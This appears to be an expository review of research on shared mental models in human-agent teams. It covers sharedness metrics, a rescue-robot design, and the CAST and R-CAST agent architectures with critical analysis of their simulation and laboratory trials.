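Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues restate and extend the definition in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* (2011). The definition starts from a set of relevant questions, Q. A model M is shared to the extent θ if every member's model can answer all the questions in Q and gives the same answers as M to at least a proportion θ of them. Limiting Q to relevant questions keeps the requirement reasonable. For example, a firefighter does not need to know the details of injuries that an ambulance crew is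 treating.

Suppose a medic and a robot are searching a building, and M is their commander's mental model of the operation. Q contains eight questions, four about the building and the victim and four about what the team intends to do.

| Question | Commander (M) | Medic | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is room 1 empty? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is room 2 empty? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where is the victim? | Room 3 | Room 3 | Room 3 |
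| Is the stairway blocked? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who goes to the victim first? | Medic | Medic | Robot |
| Who fetches the stretcher? | Robot | Robot | Medic |
| Which exit will they use? | North | South | North |
| Who reports to the commander? | Robot | Medic | Robot |

On the first four questions, the medic gives the same answer as the commander every time, and the robot does so three times. Every member must reach θ, so this part of the model is shared only to the lower of the two extents, 0.75. On the last four questions, the medic and the robot each match the commander twice, so that part is shared to the extent 0.50.

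That second figure is misleading because the medic and the robot disagree on all of the last four questions. Both will go to the victim first, and neither will fetch the stretcher. In general, two members who each agree with M on a fraction θ of the questions may agree with each other on as little as 2θ − 1 of them. This minimum is 0.8 when θ = 0.9 and zero when θ = 0.5. The score also depends on the choice of reference model. If M were the medic's own answers, the figures would be 0.75 and 0.

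The 2011 paper also weights each component of the model by its relevance to the team's performance, and the weights add up to 1. In the example, equal weights give a score of 0.625. If the medic and the robot depend heavily on each other, intentions might deserve a weight of 0.8, which lowers the score to 0.55. Jonker and her co-authors offer no independent way to set these weights and judge relevance partly from how well different teams perform. A designer who did the same could not use the score as evidence that sharing improves performance.

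The definition measures agreement but not accuracy, because accuracy can be assessed without comparing teammates. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, no researcher disputes that accuracy matters, but they disagree about whether it belongs in the concept. The distinction between agreement and accuracy partly disappears when an agent's behaviour is fixed. If a robot always reports to the commander first, people working with it can only learn this, and their expectations are either right or wrong.

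### Agreement and performance in software teams

Jonker and colleagues ran a pilot experiment in Blocks World for Teams, a simulation in which agents search nine rooms for coloured blocks and deliver six of them in a set order. Each agent can see blocks only in the room it occupies and cannot see the other agents. The researchers compared four teams of three software agents. One team did not communicate, a second exchanged facts about the blocks and rooms, a third exchanged intentions, and a fourth exchanged both.

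The fourth team finished fastest. When the order included repeated colours, exchanging only facts or only intentions was modestly better than silence, and both helped about equally. When all six colours were different, neither helped. The researchers conclude that the value of sharing a component depends on the situation. But they had programmed the agents to believe every message, so exchanging information and sharing a model were the same thing in this pilot. The fourth team's advantage could come just from having more information.

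Singh, Sonenberg and Miller later used the same simulation to vary how much the agents' tasks depended on each other. Communicating intentions contributed most to performance when interdependence was high, while communicating facts about the world contributed more when it was low. Higher sharedness also correlated with better performance, as in human teams.

Harbers, van Riemsdijk and Jonker (2012) examined how the measure relates to team performance in *Measuring sharedness of mental models and its relation to team performance*. Two years later, Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk drew on research with human teams in *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork* to argue that "more sharedness results in higher team performance" is too simple. They suggest that designers specify how much knowledge a team should share, what kind, and among whom. For example, intentions might need to be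 at least 90% shared among all members, while only the two leaders need to know what everyone else can do. If members may leave, the criterion could require at least n people to know each critical fact. In a team whose members might be captured and interrogated, ordinary members should perhaps share very little with each other.

These criteria are more useful to a designer than one overall score, but Harbers and colleagues leave the choice of criteria to experts in each field. To choose well, those experts need the kind of evidence about performance that the measure was supposed to help produce.

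### A framework for rescue robots

Jonker's definition can test whether two models agree, but it does not specify how to build one. Matthias Scheutz, Scott DeLoach and Julie Adams proposed a much more detailed design in 2017, with robots in mind. They derived five principles from research on human teams:

- Consistency: resolve conflicts that arise when members perceive different things or miss an update.
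- Reactivity: tell others about unexpected changes, and adapt goals and plans.
- Proactivity: anticipate problems, and ask for clarification or offer help early.
- Coordination: set joint goals, make assignments clear and share information truthfully.
- Knowledge stability: check information more often if it goes out of date quickly, such as a teammate's location.

The design stores information as logical statements of five kinds.

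| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and tendencies | CAPABLE(A, triage-victim): A can assess a victim's injuries |
| Current states | GOAL(A, g), BELIEVES(A, φ) and WORKLOAD(A, L): A's goal, belief and level of workload |
| Norms and obligations | SUPERIOR(A, B): A outranks B |
| Activities and equipment | A stretcher is something a capable member can use to move a victim |
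| Roles | A searcher has to search an area and report the results, and needs a map |

Rules then update these statements. If one member proposes a goal and another accepts it, both come to believe that the second member has that goal. Members must adopt a superior's plan unless it conflicts with a common goal. Under another rule, a robot adds what a teammate tells it to its own beliefs, on the assumption that teammates are truthful. A truthful teammate can still be mistaken, and the robot would then copy the mistake into its model.

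The robots can share one model instead of each keeping their own, which reduces duplication. Suppose four members of a team of six learn that room 7 has collapsed, while the two uninformed members believe it is still standing. With separate models, each of the four would need 18 entries: one for the collapse, three for the fact that the others in the group believe it, two for the uninformed members' mistaken belief, and 12 for what each of the four believes about the beliefs of the other three. That makes 72 entries. With a shared model, the four would need three entries in total, one for the collapse and two for the uninformed members' mistaken belief.

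This design includes human limits, which the two logics of teamwork do not. Sensors would estimate each person's workload from signs such as heart-rate variability, which falls under load, and speaking rate, which rises. The software would express the estimate on a scale from 0 to 100 and treat 85 or more as extreme overload. If a medic reached that level while treating a victim and reporting to the team leader, the software would compare the available members and might give the reporting to a robot. The design allows for probabilities but does not develop them, whereas some later agents use probabilistic models to infer what a person is trying to do.

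Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical emergency in which a biological contaminant has reached 50,000 people at a football game. Two human responders and two robots are assessing victims in hot, humid weather. The humans wear heavy protective clothing with a breathing apparatus that limits them to about two and a half hours. The first robot finds a victim it cannot treat and asks the nearest human for help.

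Without a shared model, the human saves energy by walking over without supplies, then asks whether the robot has any. The robot has none, so it contacts the other robots one by one until it reaches the second robot, which must ask its own human partner for permission to hand over supplies. By the time the supplies are on their way, the first human is already waiting beside the victim. With a shared model, the first robot has a record of who has supplies, so it arranges the delivery while asking for help. The second robot informs its partner before leaving, and the first robot plans which victims to assess during the treatment, which it estimates will take ten minutes.

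Besides lacking the shared model, the robots in the first version have no common list of who is carrying what. An ordinary inventory would prevent much of the delay. Other improvements come from modeling the human teammates, such as sparing a tired person from carrying supplies and not interrupting a busy one. An experiment would have to give both teams the same inventory to measure how much these contribute.

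No complete version of the design existed in 2017. Its creators had built a system that assigned tasks within a team, used it for robots that detect explosive devices, and added workload estimates for a hazardous materials scenario. In separate work, at least two robots kept a common model synchronised, but they did not monitor human performance. In one example, a person orders one robot to go to a triage site and a second robot to follow it. When someone asks the second robot where it is going, it can work out the answer from the first robot's orders.

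In another example, a human who is out of contact needs a medical kit, and each of two robots has one. The human is known to believe that the farther robot has a kit, but may not realise that the nearer one does too. The nearer robot predicts that the human will head for the farther one, so the robots swap destinations and the farther robot goes to meet the human. To make this prediction, the nearer robot has to represent a belief that differs from its own information, which it could not do with an inventory alone.

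### Whether software can share a mental model

In all these systems, "believes" and "intends" are technical terms. A robot believes that a room has collapsed if its database contains that statement or a rule derives it. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough for the robot to share a mental model with a person.

Under Jonker's definition, a person and a software agent can share a mental model, because only the answers their models give matter. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* similarly applies the concept to any expectations a system produces that can lead to useful action in advance. A robot that brings the stretcher at the right moment because it correctly predicted what the medic would need has done what a good teammate does, according to the theory of shared mental models.

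In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass rejected the comparison of robots with human teammates. They assessed robots against the requirements that research had identified for successful human teams, including trust and shared mental models. In their view, robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. They recommended that designers consider other ways of organising groups of people and robots.

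Experiments can test the part of this argument that predicts how people will react. The rest is about what machines are, and better performance by machines would not settle it alone. The SharedPlans theory requires Dan to intend that Kate succeed. A programmer can store that intention as a statement and make the robot act on it, but in Groom and Nass's view the robot still has no self that could put the team's interests before its own.

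In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. The answers may be correct, but the person does not understand them, and Searle held that a digital computer is always in the same position. If he was right, a medic and a robot could give identical answers about the stairway even though only the medic understood what a blocked stairway is.

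Despite this doubt, Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) offer a practical approach in *Understanding Is a Process*, which treats understanding as an activity that comes in degrees rather than an all-or-nothing state. Passing one test is weak evidence of understanding, because a system can pass without the intended knowledge and then fail when the question changes slightly. Researchers should therefore ask a series of questions in natural language and use the failures to find the limits of the system's understanding. This does not refute Searle, whose room could in principle pass any number of tests, but it gives a designer more information than a single score would.

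It also identifies a weakness in the definition by agreement. Someone who hears a colleague say that the stairway is blocked can reasonably assume that the colleague will not try to carry a stretcher down it. A robot may give the same answer without any rule that connects stairways with stretchers. Its agreement on the questions in Q would then poorly predict what it will do in situations outside Q. For decision support, this weakness matters more than whether the robot has a self, and researchers can test for it by asking questions the designers did not prepare for.

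Few experiments had tested anything like this when the 2022 review appeared. The review's main criticism is that researchers use inconsistent terms and lack effective measures. Some claim to have found a lasting model when they have only recorded what people know about the current situation. Others do not measure the model. In a 1999 study, the experimenters treated a shared display as equivalent to a shared task model, and reading a teammate's job description as equivalent to a shared team model.

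The review criticises the rescue-robot framework on similar grounds. Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams treat a shared mental model as something one robot can have, but in the original theory it exists only between teammates whose knowledge overlaps. Their design represents what a human probably believes but has no way to check this against what the human actually believes. A later implementation by Gervits and others (2020) synchronised models among robots and left the comparison with people for future work. The review found that, as of 2022, no study had measured the models of both the human and AI members of a team, and no formulation of a human-AI shared model had a quantitative link to better team performance.

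In 2026, Lindley and colleagues distinguished between human mental models, machine representations and compatible action, which partly resolves the complaint about terms. Measurement remains difficult. A system built on logical statements can print what it has stored, but most earlier machine-learning systems could not explain their predictions or answer interview questions. Language models can now answer the same questions as their human teammates in ordinary words, although the answers may not reveal what determines the models' behaviour.

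## Simulated agent teams: the CAST architecture and its tests

CAST, or Collaborative Agents for Simulating Teamwork, was the first full attempt to implement the psychologists' idea of a shared mental model in software. It began as a way to train people. John Yen's *From Team Intelligence to Social Intelligence* traces it to NASA's space shuttle control centre, where training whole teams was expensive. Yen and his colleagues wanted software that could coach trainees or stand in for missing teammates. A convincing stand-in would have to tell teammates what they needed to know without being asked, as members of good human teams do.

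In *CAST* (2001), Yen, Yin and colleagues presented an architecture built around proactive information delivery. In *On Modeling and Simulating Agent Teamwork in CAST* (2003), Yen, Fan and colleagues contrasted the architecture with STEAM, an earlier system by Milind Tambe. Most of STEAM's messages follow from the rules of joint intentions, and its designers have to declare which other actions depend on which information. A CAST agent infers these dependencies from the team's plan.

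### From a written plan to a message

The designer of a CAST team first uses MALLET (Multi-Agent Logic Language for Encoding Teamwork) to write down what the team knows about itself. A MALLET file lists the members, their roles and abilities, and the team's plans. It also gives each action's effects and its preconditions, which an agent must believe are met before it can act.

The early tests used Wumpus World, a textbook exercise in which agents explore a grid of caves containing gold, pits and monsters called wumpuses. A carrier can find wumpuses and pick up gold, while fighters can shoot. Zhang, Volz and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Designing Proactive Communication in Multi-Agent Teamwork*, give a plan for killing a wumpus that in simplified form has three steps:

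| Step | Who does it | What they must know first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a wumpus | Carrier | Nothing | The carrier knows its location |
| Move to the wumpus | A fighter | The wumpus's location | The fighter is close enough to shoot |
| Shoot the wumpus | The same fighter | Its location, and that it is alive | The wumpus is dead |

The plan contains no instruction to communicate. The carrier has to infer that the fighter cannot start the second step without the location. The third step also requires communication, because the other fighters can only learn that the wumpus is dead from the one that shot it.

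CAST compiles the plan into a Petri net, a standard way to represent processes in which several things happen at once. The net has places for conditions and transitions for actions, and tokens mark the conditions that currently hold. An action can occur only when every place leading into it has a token, and the tokens then move to the places for the action's effects. CAST adds control nodes, places that represent an agent's beliefs about what its teammates are doing. When an agent finishes its part of the plan, it tells the others, which update their nets.

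The logical theories of teamwork require an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs, which no program can store. In *Toward Scalable and Proactive Multi-Agent Teams*, a companion to the 2001 paper, Yen, Yin and colleagues use the net as a finite approximation of these beliefs. The carrier's net can record that a fighter has reached the second step without recording what the fighter believes the carrier believes about that.

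Each agent also stores beliefs about the world, such as where a wumpus is, and if-then rules for inferring more. The agent updates its beliefs from what it senses and what teammates tell it. Psychologists would call most of this stored information situation awareness.

An algorithm called DIARG (Dynamic Inter-Agent Rule Generator) uses this information to find ways for agents to help each other. It reads the preconditions and effects of every action and lists who might need each kind of fact and who might provide it. For example, the fighters need to know a wumpus's location, and the carrier can provide it. When the carrier learns a location, it sends that location to any fighter that appears to need it and not already have it.

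Sending every update would be wasteful if a fact changes constantly and teammates seldom use it. Zhang, Volz and colleagues, in *Proactive Information Exchange during Team Cooperation*, therefore compare how often a fact changes with how often teammates use it. If it changes more often, the agent that needs it asks. Otherwise, the agent that learns it tells the others. A fighter's position, for example, changes at almost every step but matters only when the team is choosing the fighter closest to a wumpus, so it makes sense to ask for it then.

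### Two kinds of information need

A teammate has an information need if they lack a fact and will require it for a coming action or to protect a goal. Yen, Fan and colleagues define this formally within the theory of SharedPlans. If Bel(B, I) means that agent B believes fact I, a simplified version is that Need(B, I) holds when B will not believe I in time, written ¬Bel(B, I), and at least one of these is true:

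- I is a precondition of an action that B intends to perform, or of an earlier action that would make it possible.
- The team has a goal φ that will fail if B does not know I, written ¬Bel(B, I) ⇒ ¬φ.

In one example, a team of fighters protects bombers on their way to destroy an enemy base. The fighters need to know where enemy aircraft are because they cannot fire without a target. The bombers do not fire at aircraft, so knowing the enemy's location is not a precondition for any of their actions. They still need to know it to protect their goal, because an enemy they don't know about could attack them from the side and end the mission.

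Software can find needs of the first kind more easily because DIARG can read them from the plan. To find the second kind, an agent also needs a description of what could go wrong, and a designer can't describe a threat they haven't thought of.

In both cases, agent A acts on its own belief about the need, Bel(A, Need(B, I)), which may be wrong. The theory assumes that if A believes B will need I, A will intend that B come to know it. Yen and colleagues prove from this that if A has the fact and has not already sent it, A will form a potential intention to send it. A then has to check this intention against its other commitments and the drawbacks of sending a message.

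### What a refusal teaches the sender

In the theory of joint intentions, an agent that asserts a fact is trying to get the hearer to believe it, and a refusal means that the hearer believes otherwise. Yen and colleagues add a type of message called the proactive assertion, or ProAssert, which communicates both the fact and the sender's belief that the receiver will need it. The receiver can reject either part. An agent can also use a ProAssert to correct a teammate's false belief, which the older definition of an assertion ruled out in some cases.

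Suppose a scout warns a fighter about an enemy to the east. The fighter might refuse the message because it has information that the enemy is already dead, which gives the scout reason to check its beliefs about the battlefield. Or the fighter might reply that it does not need the warning because another fighter has taken over the job. The scout's belief about the enemy may still be correct, but it can update its record of who is responsible for what.

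Refusals let an agent test its model against its teammates, but only when it sends too much information. If the scout wrongly believes that the fighter has no use for the warning, the scout doesn't send it, so there is no refusal to learn from. The fighter would then get the warning only if it realised that it lacked information and asked.

### Whether to send

A message can use up network capacity, distract a teammate or give away the sender's position. Yen and colleagues therefore have the agent compare the expected results of sending a fact and staying silent. The comparison uses the probability p that the teammate will have a use for the fact and the probability q that the teammate does not already have it. It also uses four amounts, here called V (the value of the fact), C (the penalty for sending it), W (the penalty for a wasted message) and S (the penalty for silence when the teammate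 needed to know).

| The teammate's situation | Probability | Result of sending | Result of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the fact and lacks it | pq | V − C | −S |
| Needs the fact but already has it | p(1 − q) | V − W − C | 0 |
| Does not need the fact | 1 − p | V − W − C | 0 |

Weighting each result by its probability gives V − (1 − pq)W − C for sending and −pqS for silence. The agent should send the fact if pq is greater than (W + C − V)/(W + S).

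Suppose a scout has seen an enemy and is deciding whether to tell a fighter. Let V = 10, W = 6 and S = 14. The cost of sending, C, is a fixed 2 points plus the risk to the scout. That risk is the scout's worth to the team (20 points) times the chance that the enemy detects it, times the chance that the enemy then kills it. At first these chances are 0.5 and 0.6, so C = 2 + (20 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 8. Under the plan, either of two fighters could do the job, so p is 0.5 for each.

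| Situation | p | q | C | Sending | Silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fighter has probably not heard | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 | −1.6 | −5.6 | Send |
| Another scout has probably told the fighter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 | −3.4 | −1.4 | Stay silent |
| The fighter has probably not heard, but the scout is closer to the enemy base | 0.5 | 0.8 | 14 | −7.6 | −5.6 | Stay silent |

If the fighter needs the fact for an action, the scout can estimate p from the plan. In that case, p is 1 if the plan names this fighter, 0 if it names someone else, and 1/n if it leaves a choice among n candidates. For goal protection, p depends on the situation. A weak teammate heading towards an enemy is more likely to need a warning than one the enemy is already chasing. To estimate q, the scout considers what the fighter can see, what others have told it and whether it is already doing something that requires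 the fact.

The calculation favours sending too many messages, because it counts the fact's full value even if the teammate already has the fact or has no use for it. In the example, a scout in no danger of detection would have a sending cost of only 2, so it would gain 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 points by sending a fact to a fighter that certainly does not need it. If V counted only when the teammate both needed and lacked the fact, the threshold for pq would be (W + C)/(V + W + S). This raises the threshold in the first row of the table from 0.20 to 0.47, and since pq is 0.40, the scout should stay silent there too.

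It also treats the receiver as passive, although the fighter could ask the scout for information. In the later model of Zhang, Volz and colleagues, the agent that needs a fact can ask for it, wait, or use old information, while the agent that has it can send it or stay silent. Each has to estimate what the other will do. The model limits how long an agent will wait, because otherwise the fighter could wait indefinitely for a report while the scout waits for a question.

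### Hunting wumpuses

Fan, Yen and colleagues (2006), in *MALLET*, note that a team's behaviour depends on both the plan and the intelligence of the system running it. Experimenters can therefore give two teams the same plan and vary how they communicate. In their companion paper, Yen, Yin and colleagues did this with teams of one carrier and one fighter. Each team played on five random 10-by-10 grid maps, each with five wumpuses.

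The first team used DIARG to decide whom to tell. The second had the same plan but broadcast every new fact. The third consisted of independent agents with no shared model. These are the averages per map:

| Team | Wumpuses killed | Arrows used | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared plan and DIARG | 3.8 | 3.8 | 8 |
| Shared plan and broadcasting | 4.2 | 7.2 | 189 |
| No shared model | 3.0 | 13.6 | 0 |

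DIARG reduced the number of messages by about 96%, but the team that used it killed slightly fewer wumpuses than the team that broadcast everything. The reduction could be more useful in a team that includes people, because a person who received 189 messages might well overlook the important ones, whereas a software fighter processes them all.

The comparison with the third team is less informative because those agents had neither a shared plan nor any communication. Either lack could explain why they killed fewer wumpuses and wasted so many arrows shooting in random directions. The difference in kills was also small for a test on five maps, and on one map the independent agents killed all five wumpuses while the DIARG team killed four.

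In a second set of tests, teams had a carrier and three fighters. When a team assigned the roles in advance, one fighter did all the shooting and the other two did nothing. When the agents chose the closest available fighter as they went along, the average number of actions per map fell from 54 to 43 and kills rose from 2.8 to 3.2. The agents had to find out where everyone was before choosing, so broadcasts rose from 4 to 57. When Yen and colleagues made the maps harder by adding pits, the team with fixed roles performed worse while the flexible team held steady, until at 20 pits the carrier could hardly move in either team.

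Zhang, Volz and colleagues tried to reduce communication by having agents watch each other, as people often do. A carrier that believes a fighter can see a wumpus does not report the wumpus's location. In five larger worlds with 20 wumpuses each, they compared a team that could see several cells away with one that could sense only its immediate surroundings. The team that could see farther killed 76 of the 100 wumpuses and sent about 6 messages per kill, counting questions and reports. The other team killed 23 and sent about 18 messages per kill.

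Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that their algorithms work, but the two teams sent almost the same total number of messages, 448 and 423. The first team sent fewer messages per kill mainly because it killed more wumpuses, which it could have done just by seeing further. A better comparison would have given both teams the same range of vision and let the agents in only one team reason about what their teammates could see.

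### Scouts, fighters and bombers

In their 2003 paper, Yen, Fan and colleagues tested the decision rule in a simulated battle where, unlike in the hunters' task, sending messages was dangerous. A blue team of three scouts, four fighters and six bombers tried to destroy a base at the centre of a 21-by-21 grid, defended by five red agents. Scouts could see but not shoot, fighters could shoot but not see, and bombers could only bomb the base. At least four bombers had to surround the base and attack together. The base could detect blue agents that communicated within a certain range, and detection was more likely the closer they were.

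Two versions of the blue team used the decision rule to choose when scouts should tell fighters about an enemy. In one version, scouts always warned the closest bomber, while in the other they used the rule for bombers too. Each version played 50 missions at each of five detection ranges, and the table shows how many it completed.

| Detection range of the base | Apply the rule to bombers | Always warn the bomber | Gain from the rule |
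|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| 6 | 13 | 6 | +7 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 8 | 11 | 5 | +6 |

Overall, applying the rule to bombers raised the number of completed missions from 22 to 42 out of 250, but the better team still failed about five times out of six. The two versions also tied at range 7, although the rule's advantage should tend to grow with the detection range if it helps by keeping scouts quiet when the base might detect them. Chance could easily explain the tie, since there were so few successes at each range.

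Both versions had the same plan and the same model of their teammates, so the improvement came from a better rule for using the model. The experiment did not test how the team would perform without the model.

Yen, Fan and colleagues (2006), in *Agents with shared mental models for enhancing team decision makings*, applied this work to intelligence agencies that must share information under time pressure. They added a decision-making module to CAST and ran two sets of experiments in a simulated battlefield. The first tested whether the decision-theoretic strategy improved team performance. The second tested whether information fusion, which combines information from several sources, could relieve information overload among decision makers in different places.

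The decision rule can spare an analyst irrelevant reports, but it does not help when every report is relevant and there are too many to read. Fusion can help in that case, but it may remove a detail that the analyst would have noticed. Simulation is a limited way to study how either method affects people, because a software agent does not get overloaded unless a programmer limits how much it can process. The result then depends on how closely that limit resembles human overload.

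### When everyone has the same plan

All the agents in a CAST team start with the same MALLET plan, which Yen, Yin and colleagues assume is correct. Similarity and accuracy, which researchers measure in human teams, are therefore both perfect for the plan from the start. The simulations show that agents can use such a plan to find out who needs what and to communicate efficiently. They cannot show how much the match between models contributes, because the experimenters never varied it. An experiment could vary it by giving the fighter an outdated plan and counting how many of the carrier's messages were still useful.

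Human teams are far from this ideal, as Lim and Klein found in their study of soldiers. People also improvise when a plan fails, and the 2001 version of CAST could not handle this. Zhang, Volz and colleagues called the fixed lists of needers and providers "too rigid" and proposed that agents instead infer each teammate's current goals from what that teammate had just done.

In *Collaborative Agents for C2 Teamwork Simulation*, Xu, Miller and colleagues brought CAST closer to use with human teams by connecting it to DDD (Distributed Dynamic Decision-making), a command-and-control simulation that psychologists use to study teamwork. The agents could use the same commands as human players to launch aircraft, identify intruders and attack hostile ones. But they replaced the human players, and teams that mixed humans and agents remained a long-term goal. The agents understood only messages in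 predefined formats, so a human teammate could not simply have told them about a change of plan. Xu and colleagues had done only preliminary testing when they described the system.

None of these experiments measured a person's mental model or compared it with an agent's. Yen's group later tested agents with human participants, using R-CAST, a second generation of the software.

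## Laboratory trials of decision aids in simulated command and intelligence teams

R-CAST combines CAST's way of working out what teammates need to know with a model of how experienced people decide under time pressure. In trials from 2005 onwards, Yen's group had students play military staff officers, and teams that included R-CAST agents outperformed all-human teams. But the agents also did much of the work themselves, so it is hard to tell whether a shared model contributed anything.

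### Recognition-primed decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how experts decide when they have no time to compare options. They notice that a situation resembles one they have met before, recall what worked then, and imagine how the same action would turn out now. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the action or think of another. They consider one option at a time and stop at the first that seems workable, so they may miss a better one.

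According to *On Shared Situation Awareness for Supporting Human Decision-Making Teams* (Fan, Sun and Yen, 2005), recognising a situation gives an expert the cues that deserve attention, plausible goals, expectancies about what will happen next, and an action that has worked before. The expectancies help to catch mistakes, because people who have misread a situation may not realise it until something they expected fails to happen. An expert who remembers nothing similar has to construct a story of how the situation came about before choosing an action.

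R-CAST stores this kind of knowledge as "experiences", which its programmers write with help from people who know the task. One of them, labelled e26, covers two crowds in a city:

| Part | Content of e26 |
|---|---|
| Cue | The two crowds are close to each other |
| Expectancy | They will move closer |
| Anomaly | They move apart |
| Goal | Keep the peace |
| Action | Warn that two threats are converging |

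To recognise a situation, the agent compares its current information with the cues of every relevant experience and picks the experience with the most matches. It then checks that the associated action is possible and that its expected effects would achieve the goal. This check is a simple substitute for an expert's imagination.

The agent stores its experiences in a tree, with general ones at the top and more specific ones below. The specific ones require more cues, and the agent moves down the tree as information arrives. If a crucial expectancy fails, it treats the original recognition as a serious misreading and searches all the experiences again. After a less important failure, it keeps the steps it has already taken and looks for a more specific experience that fits the new facts.

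### What a teammate needs during a decision

A CAST agent infers a teammate's information needs from the team's plan, while an R-CAST agent can also infer them from the decision the teammate is making. Suppose one agent is considering experience e26 and a second agent has the same experience in its store. The second agent can infer that the distance between the crowds matters and report the distance without being asked. After the first agent issues the warning, the second should watch which way the crowds move. If they separate, it reports the anomaly, and the first agent withdraws the warning and reopens the decision.

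This works only if the agents have similar experiences. Otherwise, the decision maker has to ask for each fact or subscribe to updates about its expectancies. Agents with identical trees can also exchange strings of ones and zeros that mark which experiences each is considering, so each can look out for facts the other is missing.

The software shows which stage of the decision process the agent has reached, such as collecting information or checking expectancies, and its human partner can take part by suggesting another cue, supplying a missing fact or overriding the agent's choice. Much of what the person and the agent share is a record of how far a decision has progressed, which is closer to situation awareness than to a mental model. The agent's stored experiences last longer than this record, but the person may or may not have similar ones.

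### Tanks, trucks and a drone

The first trial used DDD, the command simulation that Xu and colleagues had connected to CAST. In *Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2005) compared six teams of three graduate students with six teams of one student and three agents. Each team had to protect an airport and a target area, and deliver supplies from one to the other. An intelligence officer flew a drone to identify approaching units, an operations officer attacked enemies with a tank, and a logistics officer drove the supply truck.

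Every team played nine scenarios, each with 48 pairs of approaching units. Some units turned away partway through, so the operations officer had to notice the change and stop pursuing them. The units' speed ranged from 20% to 100% of the maximum, and scenarios lasted 4 to 23 minutes.

At low speeds, the human teams and the human-agent teams both destroyed every enemy unit. The human teams' results fell sharply as the speed rose, and at full speed they found the mission almost impossible, while the human-agent teams still destroyed 36% of enemy units. The overall difference in enemy units destroyed was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.001), but the difference in supplies delivered was not (p = 0.211).

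In the human teams, the intelligence officer had to open one window to identify a unit and another to pass the result on before anyone else could see it. In the human-agent teams, agents carried out these steps in software, so part of those teams' advantage at high speed may reflect the time a person needs to operate the controls.

The student in a human-agent team also had little to decide. R-CAST normally lets its human partner override it, but in this trial the student could only click a button to tell the operations agent what pattern the approaching units were following. Fan and colleagues gave students this job because people are generally better than agents at spatial reasoning. The researchers did not test agents alone or with an automatic pattern detector, so the trial cannot establish complementary performance.

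### Cadets in a simulated city

The second trial gave the person a fuller role. In *RPD-Enabled Agents Teaming with Humans for Multi-Context Decision Making*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2006) simulated a city in which a command team faced crowds, insurgents and improvised bombs. An intelligence officer read incoming reports, looked up missing details in a database and sent alerts to an operations officer. The operations officer chose which threat to handle first and which units to send from nine squads and a bomb disposal team. Capturing the most dangerous kind of insurgent took four squads and earned 200 points, while dispersing a medium-sized crowd containing a hostile activist took two squads and earned 40 or 50.

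Ten teams had two people, and ten had one person and two agents. Most participants were cadets in the US Army's Reserve Officer Training Corps, although sergeants made up two of the all-human teams. Every team played nine ten-minute scenarios. Reports arrived every 15, 10 or 5 seconds, and each could concern a different type of threat from the one before. Each type had two, three or four active targets.

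In the human-agent teams, one agent took over the intelligence officer's job completely. The second helped the cadet who played the operations officer, in four ways:

- It coloured targets red, yellow or green according to their priority.
- It showed how many units each target still required.
- It selected the type of operation and ticked boxes for important buildings near the target.
- It recommended which units to send, including units it could take from a less valuable task.

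The cadet could override any of this. The averages favoured the human-agent teams on every measure that Fan and colleagues listed:

| Measure | Human-agent teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks issued | 32.52 | 23.73 |
| Times that every unit was in use | 3.84 | 3.07 |
| Reassignments of units | 11.65 | 4.97 |
| Rate of errors in choosing the closest units | 0.207 | 0.443 |
| Rate of errors in marking nearby buildings | 0.336 | 0.556 |

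*Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making* (Fan, McNeese and colleagues, 2009), a later paper on the same trial, reports results for each type of threat. Averaged over the nine scenarios, human-agent teams dealt with 75% of insurgents, 25% of bombs and 17% of crowds, compared with 59%, 16% and 15% for human teams. The human-agent teams each had one fewer person, and their combined performance index was about 25% higher (p = 0.025).

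The advantage was about the same at all three reporting speeds and smallest in the scenarios with the most targets, whereas in 2005 it had grown with pressure. By the published averages, the human-agent teams' index was 26% higher with six active targets, 29% higher with nine and 15% higher with twelve. The gain was smaller with twelve possibly because ten units could not cover them all, however well an officer assigned the units.

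### What could have produced the gain

Replacing the human intelligence officer with an agent could account for much of the improvement. When reports switched to a new type of threat, some human officers finished working on the old type before turning to the new one. Some queried the database far more than necessary when they had time and ignored the map when they were rushed. An agent that reads each report on arrival and looks up any missing information avoids all these problems, even if it has no model of its partner.

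The aids for the operations officer could explain much of the remaining gains. In human teams, some officers under pressure sent units in blocks, such as the first four on the list, instead of finding the closest. Software can find the closest unit by calculating distances and look up the number of units a target requires in a table. These aids would produce the same gains in reassignments and choice of units in a team with no shared model. An agent also ticked the boxes for nearby buildings, so the improvement on that measure partly reflects the agent's accuracy rather than the cadet's.

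The agents also benefited from the human teams' experience. The researchers tested the human teams first, asked them for advice on priorities and used their observations to design the recommendations. The human-agent teams then played the same nine scenarios. The 2009 paper reports that people were randomly assigned to the two kinds of team, but random assignment cannot remove this advantage.

Fan and colleagues could reply that the intelligence agent had a model of its partner. It recorded what the operations officer knew and needed, and sent an alert only when a change could affect a decision. This may have spared the cadets many useless messages. To test whether it did, the researchers could have given every team the same intelligence agent and aids, but had the agent in half the teams report every change. They would also have had to ask the cadets what they expected the agents to do,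 since the trial never measured anyone's mental model.

One result does suggest that such a model matters. The table shows how often teams failed to mark nearby buildings correctly; its values are averages of the figures in the 2009 paper.

| Active targets | Human-agent teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

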